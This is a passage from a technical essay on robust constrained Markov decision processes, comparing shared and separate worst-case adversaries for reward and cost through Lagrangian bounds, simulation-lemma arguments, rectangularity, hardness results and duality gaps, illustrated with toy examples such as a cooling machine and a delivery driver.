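The shared Lagrangian also evaluates reward and cost at one model, but it does prove something about all the others. Fix a multiplier λ > 0 and suppose that a policy has shared-Lagrangian value t:

min over P of [ V(π,P) − λ(C(π,P) − d) ] = t

The expression in brackets is then at least t for every plausible model. Rearranging gives

C(π,P) − d ≤ (V(π,P) − t)/λ for every P in U

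This soft bound allows the cost to exceed the limit in models where the reward is higher than t, and the allowed excess grows with the reward. It is a poor fit for the machine, which earns the most reward in the models where it runs hottest, so the bound allows the largest excess in those models.

When λ = 1/2, the expression in brackets equals V/2 + 0.95 because V = C, so the best policy is never to cool, with value t = 1.95. The bound then permits an excess of (2 − 1.95)/0.5 = 0.1, and the machine exceeds the limit by 0.1 under every plausible model. Training with this multiplier would therefore produce an unsafe policy even if it reached the exact optimum of the shared Lagrangian.

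A larger multiplier λ tightens the bound. Let M be the highest reward possible under any policy and model, and let w be the best guaranteed reward with separate adversaries. A policy that stays within the limit under every model incurs no penalty, so its shared-Lagrangian value is at least its guaranteed reward. The best value t for any λ is therefore at least w, and the policy that attains it exceeds the limit by at most (M − w)/λ. For the machine this is about 0.273/λ, so λ = 28 is enough to keep the excess below 0.01.

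The soft bound becomes a hard one if t is at least the policy's reward under every model. This happens with λ = 2. The best policy is then to try cooling at every step. Its value is about 2.02 and no policy can earn more than 2, so the limit holds for every q. However, the guaranteed reward falls to 16/11 ≈ 1.45, below the 1.727 that a safe policy can achieve.

A Lagrangian with a fixed λ penalizes violations but does not forbid them, even when reward and cost have separate adversaries. At λ = 1/2, the separate Lagrangian also selects the policy that never cools, again with value 1.95. Its value s does at least give the worst violation directly, since the highest cost exceeds d by exactly (min V − s)/λ. The penalty becomes equivalent to a ban if the adversary may raise λ without limit after seeing the policy, as in Bossens and Nitanda's formula.

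### Only one model is real

Russel and colleagues justified using a single model by arguing that reward and cost are coupled in reality, an intuition that is hard to dismiss. The machine has one value of q, so it cools equally well whether we are adding up heat or earnings. No plausible q gives both a reward of 1.727 and a heat of 1.9.

But the operator does not know the true value of q, so the heat limit must hold at q = 0.25 and the promised reward at q = 0.75. As in the three-state example, both figures are bounds that hold whatever the true model is. A courier who does not know whether the road will be icy can promise to arrive by five o'clock and to use at most ten litres of fuel, even if ice causes late arrivals and a clear road high fuel use.

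If one plausible model has a low reward and another has a high cost, there may be no model with both. Anyone who takes the two worst cases as a forecast of a single bad outcome assumes that such a model exists, confusing "for every" with "there is". The safety claim, that the constraint holds for every plausible model, does not rely on this assumption.

The objection does apply when the claim concerns a combination of reward and cost. Suppose the operator pays 1 for each unit of heat and wants to know her worst net income. Since V = C for every q, her net income is always zero. Subtracting the separate bounds gives 1.727 − 1.9 = −0.173, a loss that cannot occur. Evaluating both quantities at the same model gives the exact answer here.

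### Limits of the guarantee

The constraint bounds an expected cost. Grand-Clément notes that the discounted total of a single run is random, and averaging over runs can hide large differences between them. With x = 8/19 and q = 0.25, the machine's expected heat is exactly 1.9, yet most runs exceed 1.9. The heat of a run equals 2 minus the discounted time in s₁. If the machine first enters s₁ at time 4 or later, cooling removes at most 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/12, which leaves the heat above 1.9. The probability that it stays out of s₁ until then is (17/19)³, or about 72%. Even at q = 0.75, about 32% of runs exceed 1.9. The machine can therefore overheat in a single run even if the constraint holds for every plausible model.

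Other measures account for the spread of outcomes. Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, observe that two policies with the same expected total may carry very different risks. They analyse robust MDPs under several such measures, including conditional value-at-risk, which is roughly the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. The splitting argument applies here too, because it works for any number that depends on the policy and the model. An engineer could therefore limit the conditional value-at-risk of the cost under the model that makes it largest. Such a limit can be much harder to meet than one on the expected cost. For the machine, the average heat over the worst tenth of runs is almost 2 at q = 0.25, even if the operator tries to cool at every step.

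The guarantee also assumes that the true model lies in U. If the true q were 0.2, the policy with x = 8/19 would have an expected heat of about 1.92. If U is the Hoeffding set that Bossens uses, it misses the true model with probability at most δ. When U contains the true model, the reward and cost bounds both hold for that model, so the engineer does not need to divide δ between them. She may also choose the policy using the same data that produced the set, because the cost bound covers every policy that passes the worst-case test.

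Whether the true model stays fixed matters less. Hahn and colleagues' definition lets the adversary choose new probabilities at every step, and the choice may depend on the whole history. For a stationary policy and a rectangular set, this freedom does not worsen the worst case, because the adversary faces an ordinary MDP and can do no better than a fixed choice in each state. If the machine's q drifts between 0.25 and 0.75, its expected heat under x = 8/19 is still at most 1.9.

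An algorithm may return a policy that meets the constraint only approximately. Ma proves a bound on the violation with two parts. One shrinks in proportion to 1/√T as the number of iterations T grows. The other does not depend on T and is proportional to the diameter of the uncertainty set, which is the largest total variation distance between two plausible distributions for the same state and action. For the machine, the diameter is 0.5. If the set is rectangular, the engineer can check the finished policy by computing its worst-case cost with the robust Bellman equation and comparing it with d. This test is valid whichever adversary the engineer used in training.

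## Are separate worst cases too cautious?

Separate adversaries are exactly as cautious as they need to be when the aim is to guarantee a minimum reward and a maximum cost. They are too cautious when the guarantee is for a quantity that combines reward and cost, such as net income or a ratio. Much of the caution people notice in robust policies comes instead from the size and rectangularity of the uncertainty set.

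A critic can reasonably object to planning for two worst cases that may never occur together. With x = 8/19, for example, no plausible q gives the cooling machine both its lowest reward, 1.727, and its highest heat, 1.9.

### The corner of the box

For a fixed policy, we can plot each plausible model as a point, with reward on the horizontal axis and cost on the vertical axis. The reward adversary picks the leftmost point and the cost adversary picks the highest. Together, their worst cases give the top-left corner of the smallest box around the points, and this corner may be far from every point. For the machine, the points form a diagonal line from (1.727, 1.727) to (1.9, 1.9), and the corner is at (1.727, 1.9).

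Requiring reward of at least t and cost of at most d restricts a policy's points to the region to the right of one vertical line and below one horizontal line. All the points lie in this region exactly when the corner, which pairs the lowest reward with the highest cost, lies in it. Testing the corner therefore rejects no policy that meets both requirements.

When reward and cost are combined into a single score, the boundary between good and bad scores is a slanted line. All the points can lie on the good side of this line while the corner, which pairs the worst reward with the worst cost, lies on the bad side. Separate worst cases are then too cautious, because they give a worse score than any of the points does.

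### Scores that combine reward and cost

Suppose there is no heat limit, but the operator pays 1.1 for each unit of heat. Since V = C, her net income V − 1.1C is −0.1·V. If she never cools, it is −0.2 for every q. If she tries to cool at every step, it lies between −0.178 and −0.145. But the separate worst cases give −0.2 for never cooling and 1.455 − 1.1 × 1.778 = −0.501 for always trying. An operator who ranked policies by these figures would never cool, even though that is the worse policy under every plausible model.

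With a real price λ, the remedy is to use one adversary for the combined reward r − λc.

Separate worst cases can also understate the ratio of reward to cost. The machine earns exactly 1 per unit of heat under every q, but dividing the separate bounds for x = 8/19 gives 1.727/1.9, or about 0.91. When costs are positive, V/C is at least k under every model if and only if V − kC is at least zero under every model, so a shared adversary with multiplier k and limit 0 can test the ratio exactly.

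Regret is how much a policy falls short of the best policy for the true model. In the three-state example, suppose the best policy reaches the same states with the same probabilities but earns 1 more from each. The regret is then 1 under every model. Using separate worst cases, we would compare the best policy's highest reward, 9.2, with the other policy's lowest, 4.2, and get a regret of 5.

Some claims need only one of two conditions to hold. A firm, for example, may survive low income or high costs but not both at once. With x = 8/19, the machine's reward equals its heat for every q, so either the reward is at least 1.8 or the heat is at most 1.8. Neither condition holds for every q, so separate bounds on reward and heat cannot prove that at least one condition holds for each q.

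### How far apart the two Lagrangians can be

The shared and separate Lagrangians are both combined scores, so they can differ. For a fixed policy π and multiplier λ, write

L_sep = V(π,P_V) − λ( C(π,P_C) − d )

L_sh = min over P in U of [ V(π,P) − λ( C(π,P) − d ) ]

where P_V is the reward-worst model and P_C the cost-worst model. No model has a lower reward than P_V or a higher cost than P_C, so the expression in brackets is never below L_sep. The shared Lagrangian is therefore at least as large as the separate one.

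For an upper bound on the difference, use the fact that a minimum is no larger than the value at any particular model. At P_V this gives

L_sh ≤ V(π,P_V) − λ( C(π,P_V) − d )

and subtracting L_sep leaves λ[ C(π,P_C) − C(π,P_V) ]. At P_C, the cost terms cancel instead and leave V(π,P_C) − V(π,P_V). Both bounds hold, so

0 ≤ L_sh − L_sep ≤ min{ λ[ C(π,P_C) − C(π,P_V) ], V(π,P_C) − V(π,P_V) }

If several models tie for the lowest reward, the bound holds for each, and the one with the highest cost gives the tightest result.

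For the machine at x = 1, the bound is exact for every λ. When λ = 1, the lowest reward is 16/11 ≈ 1.455 and the highest heat is 16/9 ≈ 1.778. The reward and heat cancel in the shared Lagrangian, so it equals the limit, 1.9. The separate Lagrangian is 1.455 − 1.778 + 1.9 = 1.577. The difference is 0.323, and both terms in the bound are also 0.323. For other values of λ, the difference and the bound are both 0.323 times the smaller of λ and 1.

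The bound need not be exact. In the three-state example with λ = 1, the Lagrangians differ by 1.0, while the two terms are 1.4 and 2.8. The adversary's best single model in this example is neither P_V nor P_C.

The second term does not depend on λ, so with one constraint the difference stays bounded however large the multiplier becomes. It also has a bound that requires no knowledge of the worst models. Let rewards lie between 0 and R, and let c now stand for the total variation diameter of the uncertainty set. (Total variation distance is half the L1 distance.) Then

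V(π,P_C) − V(π,P_V) ≤ γcR/(1 − γ)²

This is a form of the simulation lemma, which bounds how much a policy's value can change when the model changes. The proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) writes the difference in value as a discounted sum of one-step errors:

V(π,P) − V(π,P′) = Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹ E under P of [ Σₛ′ ( P(s′|sₜ,aₜ) − P′(s′|sₜ,aₜ) ) v′(s′) ]

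Here v′(s′), the policy's value from state s′ under P′, lies between 0 and R/(1 − γ). Replacing one distribution with another at distance c changes an expected value by at most c times the range of the values, so each one-step error is at most cR/(1 − γ). The weights γᵗ⁺¹ sum to γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying the two gives the bound. If one-step costs lie between 0 and K, the same argument bounds the first term by λγcK/(1 − γ)².

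For the machine, γ = 0.5, c = 0.5 and R = 1, so the bound is 1, about three times the true difference. With a long horizon, the bound can become too loose to be useful. At γ = 0.99 and c = 0.1, it is 990, although no policy can earn more than 100.

A sharper bound comes from running the two models side by side and letting them make the same transition whenever possible. At each step they separate with probability at most c, and until then they earn the same reward. The resulting bound is

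γcR / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γ + γc) ]

which is 0.67 for the machine and about 91 in the long-horizon case. For small c it is nearly the same as the first bound. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove that the original lemma is the tightest possible linear approximation as the model error approaches zero.

Even so, both bounds are informative only when the uncertainty set is small. With γ = 0.9, c must be at most about 0.011 to bring the linear bound down to a tenth of the largest possible reward. For the Hoeffding set with five states, two actions and δ = 0.05, about 142,000 observations of each state-action pair are enough, because the diameter of an L1 ball in total variation is at most its L1 radius. With less data, it is better to compute V and C at the two worst models and use the first bound directly.

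### When the formulations agree

For λ > 0, the two Lagrangians are equal exactly when one plausible model gives the policy both its lowest reward and its highest cost. If such a model exists, the shared adversary can choose it and reach L_sep. Conversely, if the Lagrangians are equal, the shared adversary's chosen model must attain both extremes, because its reward cannot be below the minimum and its cost cannot exceed the maximum. In either case, the reward and cost under separate adversaries are the policy's reward and cost in that one model.

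A broken machine gives a simple case. Each step costs 1 until a repair succeeds, with probability q between 0.25 and 0.75, and after that the machine earns 1 per step forever. With γ = 1/2,

C = 2/(1 + q)

V = 2q/(1 + q)

A low q delays the earnings and prolongs the costs, so q = 0.25 is worst for both, with a reward of 0.4 and a cost of 1.6. In larger problems with L1 balls, the same shift of probability is worst for both if, at every state-action pair, the next states with higher future reward have lower future cost.

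Whether shared and separate adversaries give the same Lagrangian depends on the policy. If the operator of the cooling machine never cools, q has no effect, so every model is a worst case for both reward and heat, and the two Lagrangians are equal. If she always tries to cool, they differ by up to 0.323.

One model can also produce both worst cases when reward and cost depend on independent parts of the uncertainty. Suppose a depot sends half its jobs to a workshop and half to a store. A workshop job earns 10 with probability p, which is between 0.6 and 0.9. A store job breaks something worth 4 with probability b, which is between 0.1 and 0.3. The expected reward per job is 5p and the expected cost is 2b. If p and b can vary independently within these ranges, the model with p = 0.6 and b = 0.3 gives both the lowest reward, 3, and the highest cost, 0.6.

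In general, this works if we can take some transitions from P_V and the rest from P_C and still have a plausible model. Grand-Clément gives an equivalent definition of s-rectangularity as the ability to mix any two models in this way, state by state.

If humidity affects both the workshop and the store, so that p and b always rise together, no plausible model has p = 0.6 and b = 0.3. The bounds of 3 and 0.6 are each still correct. If an engineer ignored humidity and used a rectangular set, the shared and separate formulations would agree, but only because the set would include a model that attains both bounds and cannot occur.

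### Several constraints

With several costs, each constraint needs its own worst model for the same reason that reward and cost do. Ma and Varagapriya both state the problem this way. For costs C₁, …, Cₘ with cost-worst models P₁, …, Pₘ and multipliers λ₁, …, λₘ, evaluating the shared Lagrangian at P_V gives

L_sh − L_sep ≤ Σᵢ λᵢ [ Cᵢ(π,Pᵢ) − Cᵢ(π,P_V) ]

With several costs, the bound that did not depend on λ no longer holds, because the worst model for one cost may not be the worst for the others. Suppose the operator also limits the machine's downtime, its discounted time in the cooling state. Downtime is highest at q = 0.75 and heat at q = 0.25, but they add up to 2 under every model. If she always tries to cool, their separate maxima add up to 1.778 + 0.545 = 2.323. With the same multiplier λ on both constraints, the Lagrangians differ by 0.323λ, which grows without limit as λ increases.

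Extra constraints can also make a problem infeasible for reasons other than separate adversaries. Suppose the heat limit is 1.9 and the downtime limit is 0.2. The machine meets both limits when xq is between 2/19 and 2/9. An operator who knew q could choose a suitable x. But q can vary by a factor of three, while the allowed range for xq spans a factor of only about 2.1, so no single x works for every q. The problem is infeasible because the operator must choose x without knowing q, as in Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's linear program. If she relaxes the downtime limit to 0.3, any x between 0.421 and 0.471 meets both limits for every q.

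### The size of the set

For the machine with only a heat limit, all the caution comes from the range of q. If q lies between q_min and q_max, the best guaranteed reward is

4 / [ 2 + (2/19)·(q_max/q_min) ]

This is 1.727 for the range from 0.25 to 0.75, 1.854 for the range from 0.4 to 0.6, and 1.9 when the operator knows q. Bossens and Nitanda note that a tighter set allows a better policy in the true environment, if the set still contains that environment.

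Varagapriya measured this effect on a machine-replacement problem with seven states and a discount factor of 0.6. The owner minimises the working cost while keeping the opportunity cost at or below 170, and each cost has its own worst case throughout. The parameter σ controls the size of most of the uncertainty. A transition with estimated probability p̄ can lose up to σp̄ or gain up to σ(1 − p̄). In some runs Varagapriya added a budget that limits the Euclidean norm of all deviations out of a state to 0.01. The table gives the guaranteed working cost. "At most" marks the best policy the solver found within four hours without proving it optimal.

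| σ | Without the budget | With the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92.7 | 90.0 |
| 0.03 | 107.9 | 90.3 |
| 0.05 | 122.5 | at most 90.4 |
| 0.07 | 137.5 | at most 90.4 |
| 0.1 | at most 160.0 | at most 90.4 |
| 0.3 | no feasible policy | at most 90.4 |

Without the budget, raising σ from 0.01 to 0.07 increases the guaranteed cost by 48%. One likely reason is that σ also applies to transitions with an estimated probability of zero. At σ = 0.07, an unrepaired machine in its best state, with a working cost of 61, can jump with probability 0.07 to a state with a working cost of 800. The budget rules out such large jumps, but it assumes much more about the true model, and the guarantee holds only if the data justify that assumption.

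### Rectangularity

Mankowitz and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* that nature can choose any transition model from a rectangular set at each time step. This freedom can be unrealistic. Suppose a robot performs one task in each of two rooms with the same kind of floor. The first task needs grip and succeeds with probability g, which is between 0.25 and 0.75. In the second, the robot must slide a crate, and it succeeds with probability 1 − g. The expected number of completed tasks is g + (1 − g) = 1 for every value of g. A rectangular set allows a slippery floor in the first room and a rough one in the second, so its worst case is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

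Rectangularity has halved the guarantee here, even though the problem has no cost. A shared adversary using the same set would not raise it. If the problem also had a cost, rectangularity could overstate the worst-case cost in the same way.

Linking the transitions does not always reduce this caution. Grand-Clément studies factor sets, in which every transition distribution is a known mixture of a few unknown distributions, called factors. If the factors vary independently within compact sets and the reward does not depend on the next state, a policy has the same worst-case reward as if the adversary could choose separately for every state and action. The adversary does the most harm by making each factor lead to states with low future value, and the same choice is worst wherever the factor appears. This result also applies to the cost and to r − λc, so replacing the rectangular set with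 the factor set changes neither Lagrangian.

Another approach, which Grand-Clément also describes, is the "lightning does not strike twice" model, in which the adversary may deviate from the estimated transitions at most k times along a trajectory. To evaluate a policy, one adds the number of deviations so far to the state, which makes k + 1 copies of the original problem.

For the cooling machine with x = 8/19 and an estimate of q = 0.5, the expected heat is 1.810 with no deviations. The adversary sees each action before it chooses the transitions, so with one deviation it does the most harm by waiting for the first attempt at cooling. Setting q = 0.25 for that attempt raises the expected heat to 1.877, still below the unrestricted worst case of 1.9. Setting q = 0.75 instead lowers the expected reward to 1.743, compared with 1.727 in the unrestricted case. The heat bound fails if q is really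 0.25 at every step, and the reward bound fails if q is really 0.75 at every step. An operator who wants the best policy for this model also needs to know how many deviations have occurred, which Grand-Clément notes may not be clear from the states alone.

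## Why is one adversary easier to compute with?

For a fixed multiplier λ, the shared Lagrangian is the worst-case value of a single reward, r − λc. If the uncertainty set is rectangular, solving the robust Bellman equation therefore gives the best policy for this Lagrangian. The separate Lagrangian combines worst cases from two different models, and no equation of this kind gives its best policy. Checking a policy is still easy with separate adversaries, but finding a good one can be very hard.

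### One reward and one recursion

Under any single model P, the Lagrangian is the discounted total of r − λc plus the constant λd. Apart from this constant, minimising over P therefore gives the worst-case value of π in a robust MDP with reward r − λc, and for an sa-rectangular set the best policy solves

v(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) − λc(s,a) + γ · min over p in Uₛₐ of Σₛ′ p(s′) v(s′) ]

Robust value iteration applies the right-hand side repeatedly and stores one value per state. At γ = 0.9, it reduces the largest error a hundredfold in about 44 sweeps. A method that learns from samples needs one simulator. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that, for rectangular sets, the time needed to find a near-optimal policy grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions.

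For the cooling machine, the equations are

v₁ = ½ v₀

v₀ = 1 − λ + ½ max{ v₀, min over q of [ (1 − q) v₀ + q v₁ ] }

where the first option in the maximum is to leave the machine running and the second is to try to cool it. If λ < 1, running is worth more than cooling, so the operator never cools and v₀ = 2(1 − λ). If λ > 1, both values are negative and cooling is the better state. The operator then tries to cool at every step, the adversary sets q = 0.25, and v₀ = (16/9)(1 − λ).

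### Two worst cases do not add up

With one known model, adding two value functions gives the value function of the summed rewards. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) observes that this does not hold for robust values, because each may have a different worst-case model.

Suppose a dispatcher sends a driver to the airport with an unknown probability g between 0.2 and 0.8, and into town otherwise. An airport job earns 12 and uses 10 litres of fuel, while a town job earns 4 and uses 2 litres. With λ = 1, and without discounting or the constant λd, the Lagrangian for a single model is expected reward minus expected cost. This difference is 2 for either job, so it is 2 under every model. Separate adversaries instead combine the lowest expected reward, 5.6 at g = 0.2, with the highest expected cost, 8.4 at g = 0.8, which gives a Lagrangian of 5.6 − 8.4 = −2.8.

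A policy can be *evaluated* with two robust Bellman equations, one for reward and one for cost. The difficulty comes in choosing the policy. Suppose that at either place the driver may also take a parcel, which earns 2 and uses 1 litre. At a price of 1 per litre this looks like a good deal everywhere, and under every plausible model taking both parcels gives the highest reward minus cost. The separate Lagrangian gives a different answer:

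| Parcel taken at | Change in lowest reward | Change in highest cost | Change in separate Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Town | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | +1.4 |

The driver should refuse the parcel at the airport and take it in town. Under the reward-worst model, the driver rarely ends up at the airport, so extra earnings there add little to the guaranteed reward. Under the cost-worst model, the driver usually ends up there, so extra fuel there adds a lot to the highest cost.

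### A different price in every state

The policy gradient shows the same effect in general. Let μ_V(s) and μ_C(s) be the discounted visit frequencies of state s under the reward-worst and cost-worst models. Let Q_V(s,a) be the total reward from taking action a in s and then following π under the reward-worst model, and define Q_C(s,a) in the same way for cost and the cost-worst model. If both worst models are unique, the derivative of the separate Lagrangian with respect to π(a|s) is

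μ_V(s) Q_V(s,a) − λ μ_C(s) Q_C(s,a)

Wherever μ_V(s) is positive, this equals

μ_V(s) [ Q_V(s,a) − λ · (μ_C(s)/μ_V(s)) · Q_C(s,a) ]

The weight on cost in state s is therefore λ times the ratio of the two visit frequencies. With a shared adversary, both frequencies come from the same model, so the ratio is 1 and the weight is λ in every state. With separate adversaries, the driver's ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4 at the airport and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 in town. A parcel earns 2 per litre, which is less than the weight at the airport and more than the weight in town.

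The ratio also changes with the policy. For the cooling machine in its running state, it is 1 if the operator never cools, 1.10 at x = 8/19, and 1.22 if she tries to cool at every step. Fixing the prices in advance therefore doesn't work, because they are correct only for the policy used to compute them.

A Bellman equation works backwards, determining the action in a state from what can happen afterwards. But the price at the airport depends on how likely the driver is to get there under each worst model, and the equation for the parcel decision doesn't include those probabilities.

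### Why value iteration fails for a fixed multiplier

Ganguly and colleagues reject robust value iteration on the combined value because reward and constraint may have different worst models. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) considers update rules that score each action in a state using only the current value estimates, then average these scores using the policy's probabilities. With such a rule, the best choice in each state is the action with the highest score, which makes value iteration practical. The paper proves that no such rule can contract towards the combined robust value for every policy and every λ.

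The driver example gives a short proof of the same kind. Suppose the airport parcel instead earns 1 and uses 1 litre. With λ = 1, taking it leaves the combined value at the airport unchanged at 2. But at the dispatcher, the lowest reward rises by 0.2 and the highest cost by 0.8, so the separate Lagrangian falls by 0.6. A rule that uses only the combined values of the airport and the town must give the dispatcher the same value whether or not the driver takes the parcel, so it is wrong in at least one case. This proof also avoids a sign problem in Zhang and colleagues, who require a utility to be above a threshold but subtract it in their Lagrangian instead of adding it.

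The same model can be worst for both reward and utility when the uncertainty set is a contamination set, in which each plausible distribution mixes the estimated one, with weight 1 − β, and an arbitrary one, with weight β. This happens if there is a fail state, which the system can never leave and in which reward and utility are both zero, their lowest possible values. Both adversaries then put all of the weight β on the fail state, and the problem for fixed λ becomes an ordinary MDP with the estimated transitions and discount factor γ(1 − β). For example, if γ = 0.95 and β = 0.1, the discount factor becomes 0.855. For a constraint on cost, the fail state would need to have the highest cost as well as the lowest reward.

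### Gradients that cancel

Gradient methods find the worst model for reward and the worst model for cost under the current policy, add the two gradients and take a small step, so they do not need a recursion for the combined value. Wang and colleagues prove that their version converges to a stationary point, where no small change to the policy gives a first-order improvement. Such a point is always optimal with one known model if the starting distribution covers all states, but it may not be with separate adversaries.

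The cooling machine already has such a trap. Its separate Lagrangian is

4/(2 + 0.75x) − λ[ 4/(2 + 0.25x) − 1.9 ]

With separate adversaries and λ = 2.8, the Lagrangian is 1.720 at x = 0, falls slightly until x is about 0.14, and then rises to 1.797 at x = 1. Gradient ascent from x = 0.2 ends at x = 1, the better policy. From x = 0.1, it ends at x = 0, where the operator never cools the machine and the heat limit is exceeded under every model. With a shared adversary and the same λ, the Lagrangian rises with x throughout, so gradient ascent reaches x = 1 from any starting point.

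*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* proves that the loss from such a trap can be large. For every discount factor, there is a problem with only two plausible models in which some policy is strictly better than all nearby policies, yet its Lagrangian is worse than the best one by at least

3γ / [ 16(1 − γ) ]

At γ = 0.9 this is about 1.7, while a total cost can be at most 10. The starting distribution covers every state, so unvisited states do not cause the trap. The trap can occur even with an optimal multiplier, since the multiplier in the example solves the dual problem for a suitable cost limit.

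The construction minimises an objective cost subject to a limit on a second cost. It compares a policy that always takes action a₁ with one that always takes a₂. For both policies, model P₁ is worst for the objective and P₂ is worst for the constraint. Starting from "always a₂", a small shift towards a₁ lowers the objective cost under P₁ but raises the constraint cost under P₂. In the basic version, the gradients of these two costs add up to the same number for both actions in each state, so shifting probability between the actions has no first-order effect on the sum. A small adjustment that favours a₂ makes "always a₂" a strict local optimum, even though "always a₁" has a better Lagrangian value.

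### Easy to check, hard to optimise

With separate adversaries, checking a finished policy takes only one robust evaluation for the reward and one for each cost. Finding the policy is a different matter. Kitamura and colleagues prove that, even on an sa-rectangular set, it is NP-hard to decide whether *any* policy satisfies all the cost limits. Their proof encodes 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every clause in a formula. Each clause offers three alternatives, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₅ is true", and at least one must hold. The decision problem works as follows:

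1. From the start, the adversary sends the policy to the state of one clause.
2. There, the policy chooses one of the clause's three alternatives and moves to the state of the variable it mentions.
3. In that state, the policy chooses true or false at every step and stays there forever.
4. Each clause has its own cost, which is lower if the choice makes the selected alternative hold. An extra charge in the clause's own state ensures that the worst model for this cost leads there.

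Each variable has only one state, so the policy must act the same way there whichever clause led to it. Some policy meets all the limits if and only if some assignment satisfies the formula. If no assignment does, every policy exceeds at least one limit by at least γ²/(2(2 − γ)), or about 0.37 at γ = 0.9. Allowing a smaller violation than this does not make the problem easier.

The construction needs one cost limit per clause, so the number of limits grows with the formula. It leaves open whether the problem is hard with a single limit, as in most of the examples here. It does show that the difficulty comes from combining constraints with uncertainty. With a known model, the problem is a linear program for any number of limits, and without limits, robust value iteration solves it. The problem also stays easy on this set with a shared adversary and fixed multipliers, because all the costs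 then enter one reward.

A single adversary loses this advantage if the uncertainty set is not rectangular. Kitamura and colleagues prove that finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard when the set is a finite list of models, even with one cost and no constraint. Evaluating a fixed policy is still easy, since one can try each model in turn.

They also give a small example of a trap, with two models and γ = 0.9. Under the first model, a₁ leads to s₁ from both main states, s₁ and s₂, while a₂ is safe in s₂ but leads from s₁ to a state that costs 1. The second model swaps the roles of s₁ and s₂. Always taking a₁ has a worst-case cost of 0.1, which comes only from runs that start in the costly state, whereas always taking a₂ has a worst-case cost of 0.505. But any small shift from a₂ towards a₁ raises the worst-case cost, because the policy then sometimes takes a₁ in the safe state and moves to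 the dangerous one, where it usually takes a₂.

Even evaluating one policy can be hard for some structured sets. Grand-Clément proves that it is NP-hard for factor sets, even with a single factor, whereas Kitamura and colleagues list these sets among those that allow efficient evaluation. The two papers probably differ because they use different rewards. With one factor w, every next state is an independent draw from w. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, the expected total is linear in w and easy to minimise. If the reward also depends on the next state, the total is quadratic in w, and minimising it can be NP-hard.

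### Methods that avoid the Lagrangian

Three methods keep separate adversaries for reward and cost. Each compares the two worst-case values and works on one at a time, so it never adds the reward and cost gradients.

The method in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* tries a reward threshold t and looks for a policy that minimises the larger of two gaps, t − min V and max C − d. If it can reduce the larger gap to zero, t is achievable and it tries a higher t next; otherwise it tries a lower one. Halving the range each time locates the highest achievable t to within 0.1 on a scale of 100 in about ten tries. For the cooling machine, the first gap rises with x and the second falls, so the search for x can't get stuck in a poor local optimum. The paper originally claimed that, in general, about ε⁻⁴ robust evaluations, up to logarithmic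 factors, were enough to reach accuracy ε. An erratum withdraws this claim because the larger of the two gaps can also have local optima. The search over t is still valid, but only if another method can solve the problem for each t.

**A single maximum.** Ganguly and colleagues avoid the search over t by minimising the larger of two quantities, the objective cost divided by a large constant and the greatest excess over any limit. When the policy breaks a limit by enough, the excess is the larger of the two and the next step reduces it. Otherwise, the step reduces the objective cost. If the best policy satisfies the limits with a known margin ξ, they prove that order ξ⁻²ε⁻² iterations give a policy within ε of the optimum that breaks no limit. Without a known margin, the method needs order ε⁻⁴ iterations and may exceed the limits by up to ε.

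These iteration counts rest on two strong assumptions. The first is that one policy minimises this maximum from every starting state. The second is that γp(s′|s,a) is at most βp₀(s′|s,a) for some β < 1, where p₀ is the estimated model. At γ = 0.9, this means no plausible model can raise the probability of a next state by more than about 11% of its estimated value. The 3-SAT construction violates the second assumption once it has more than a few clauses, so the counts do not contradict the hardness result.

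**Rectification.** Ma's method reduces the worst-case violation when the policy breaks a constraint and otherwise improves the worst-case reward. Part of its error bound shrinks as 1/√T over T iterations, so reducing that part to ε takes order ε⁻² iterations. The bound also has a part proportional to the diameter of the uncertainty set, which more iterations do not reduce. Ganguly and colleagues argue that a method of this type may not be guaranteed to reach a chosen accuracy in finite time, even with finitely many states.

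## Why does Lagrangian duality fail with separate adversaries?

The separate Lagrangian is hard to maximise, and even maximising it exactly would leave a duality gap. With a known model, the gap is zero because one policy can average the visit frequencies of two others. With separate adversaries, one policy would have to average the frequencies under both the reward-worst model and the cost-worst model, and often no policy can. For the cooling machine with a heat limit of 1.9, the highest reward that a stationary policy can guarantee is 1.7273, while the best dual bound is 1.7545.

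### Where the averaging argument breaks

Paternain and colleagues' proof for a known model relies on the fact that, for any two policies, some policy has the average of their occupancy measures. When the model is uncertain, a policy's guaranteed reward is still a sum of rewards weighted by visit frequencies, but the frequencies come from the model that gives the policy the least reward. Wang and colleagues prove that the set of these worst-case frequencies can be non-convex. For example, the driver goes to the airport with an unknown probability g between 0.2 and 0.8, and into town otherwise. If every job earns 1 and the driver may refuse jobs, the worst g is 0.2 when the driver accepts jobs only at the airport and 0.8 when the driver accepts them only in town.

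Averaging the two tables of visit frequencies with weights 1/4 and 3/4 gives a table in which the driver goes to the airport 65% of the time and accepts about 8% of the jobs there and 43% of the jobs in town. Only one policy has these acceptance rates, and its worst g is 0.8, not 0.65. The averaged table is therefore not the worst-case table of any policy.

Ganguly and colleagues attribute the failure of strong duality to this non-convexity. Non-convexity does invalidate the known-model proof, but it is neither sufficient nor necessary for a duality gap. The driver's problem has no gap. The policy does not affect where the driver goes, so for each g the expected reward and cost are linear in the acceptance probabilities. The lowest reward over g is therefore concave in these probabilities and the highest cost is convex, so convex duality gives a zero gap under Slater's condition.

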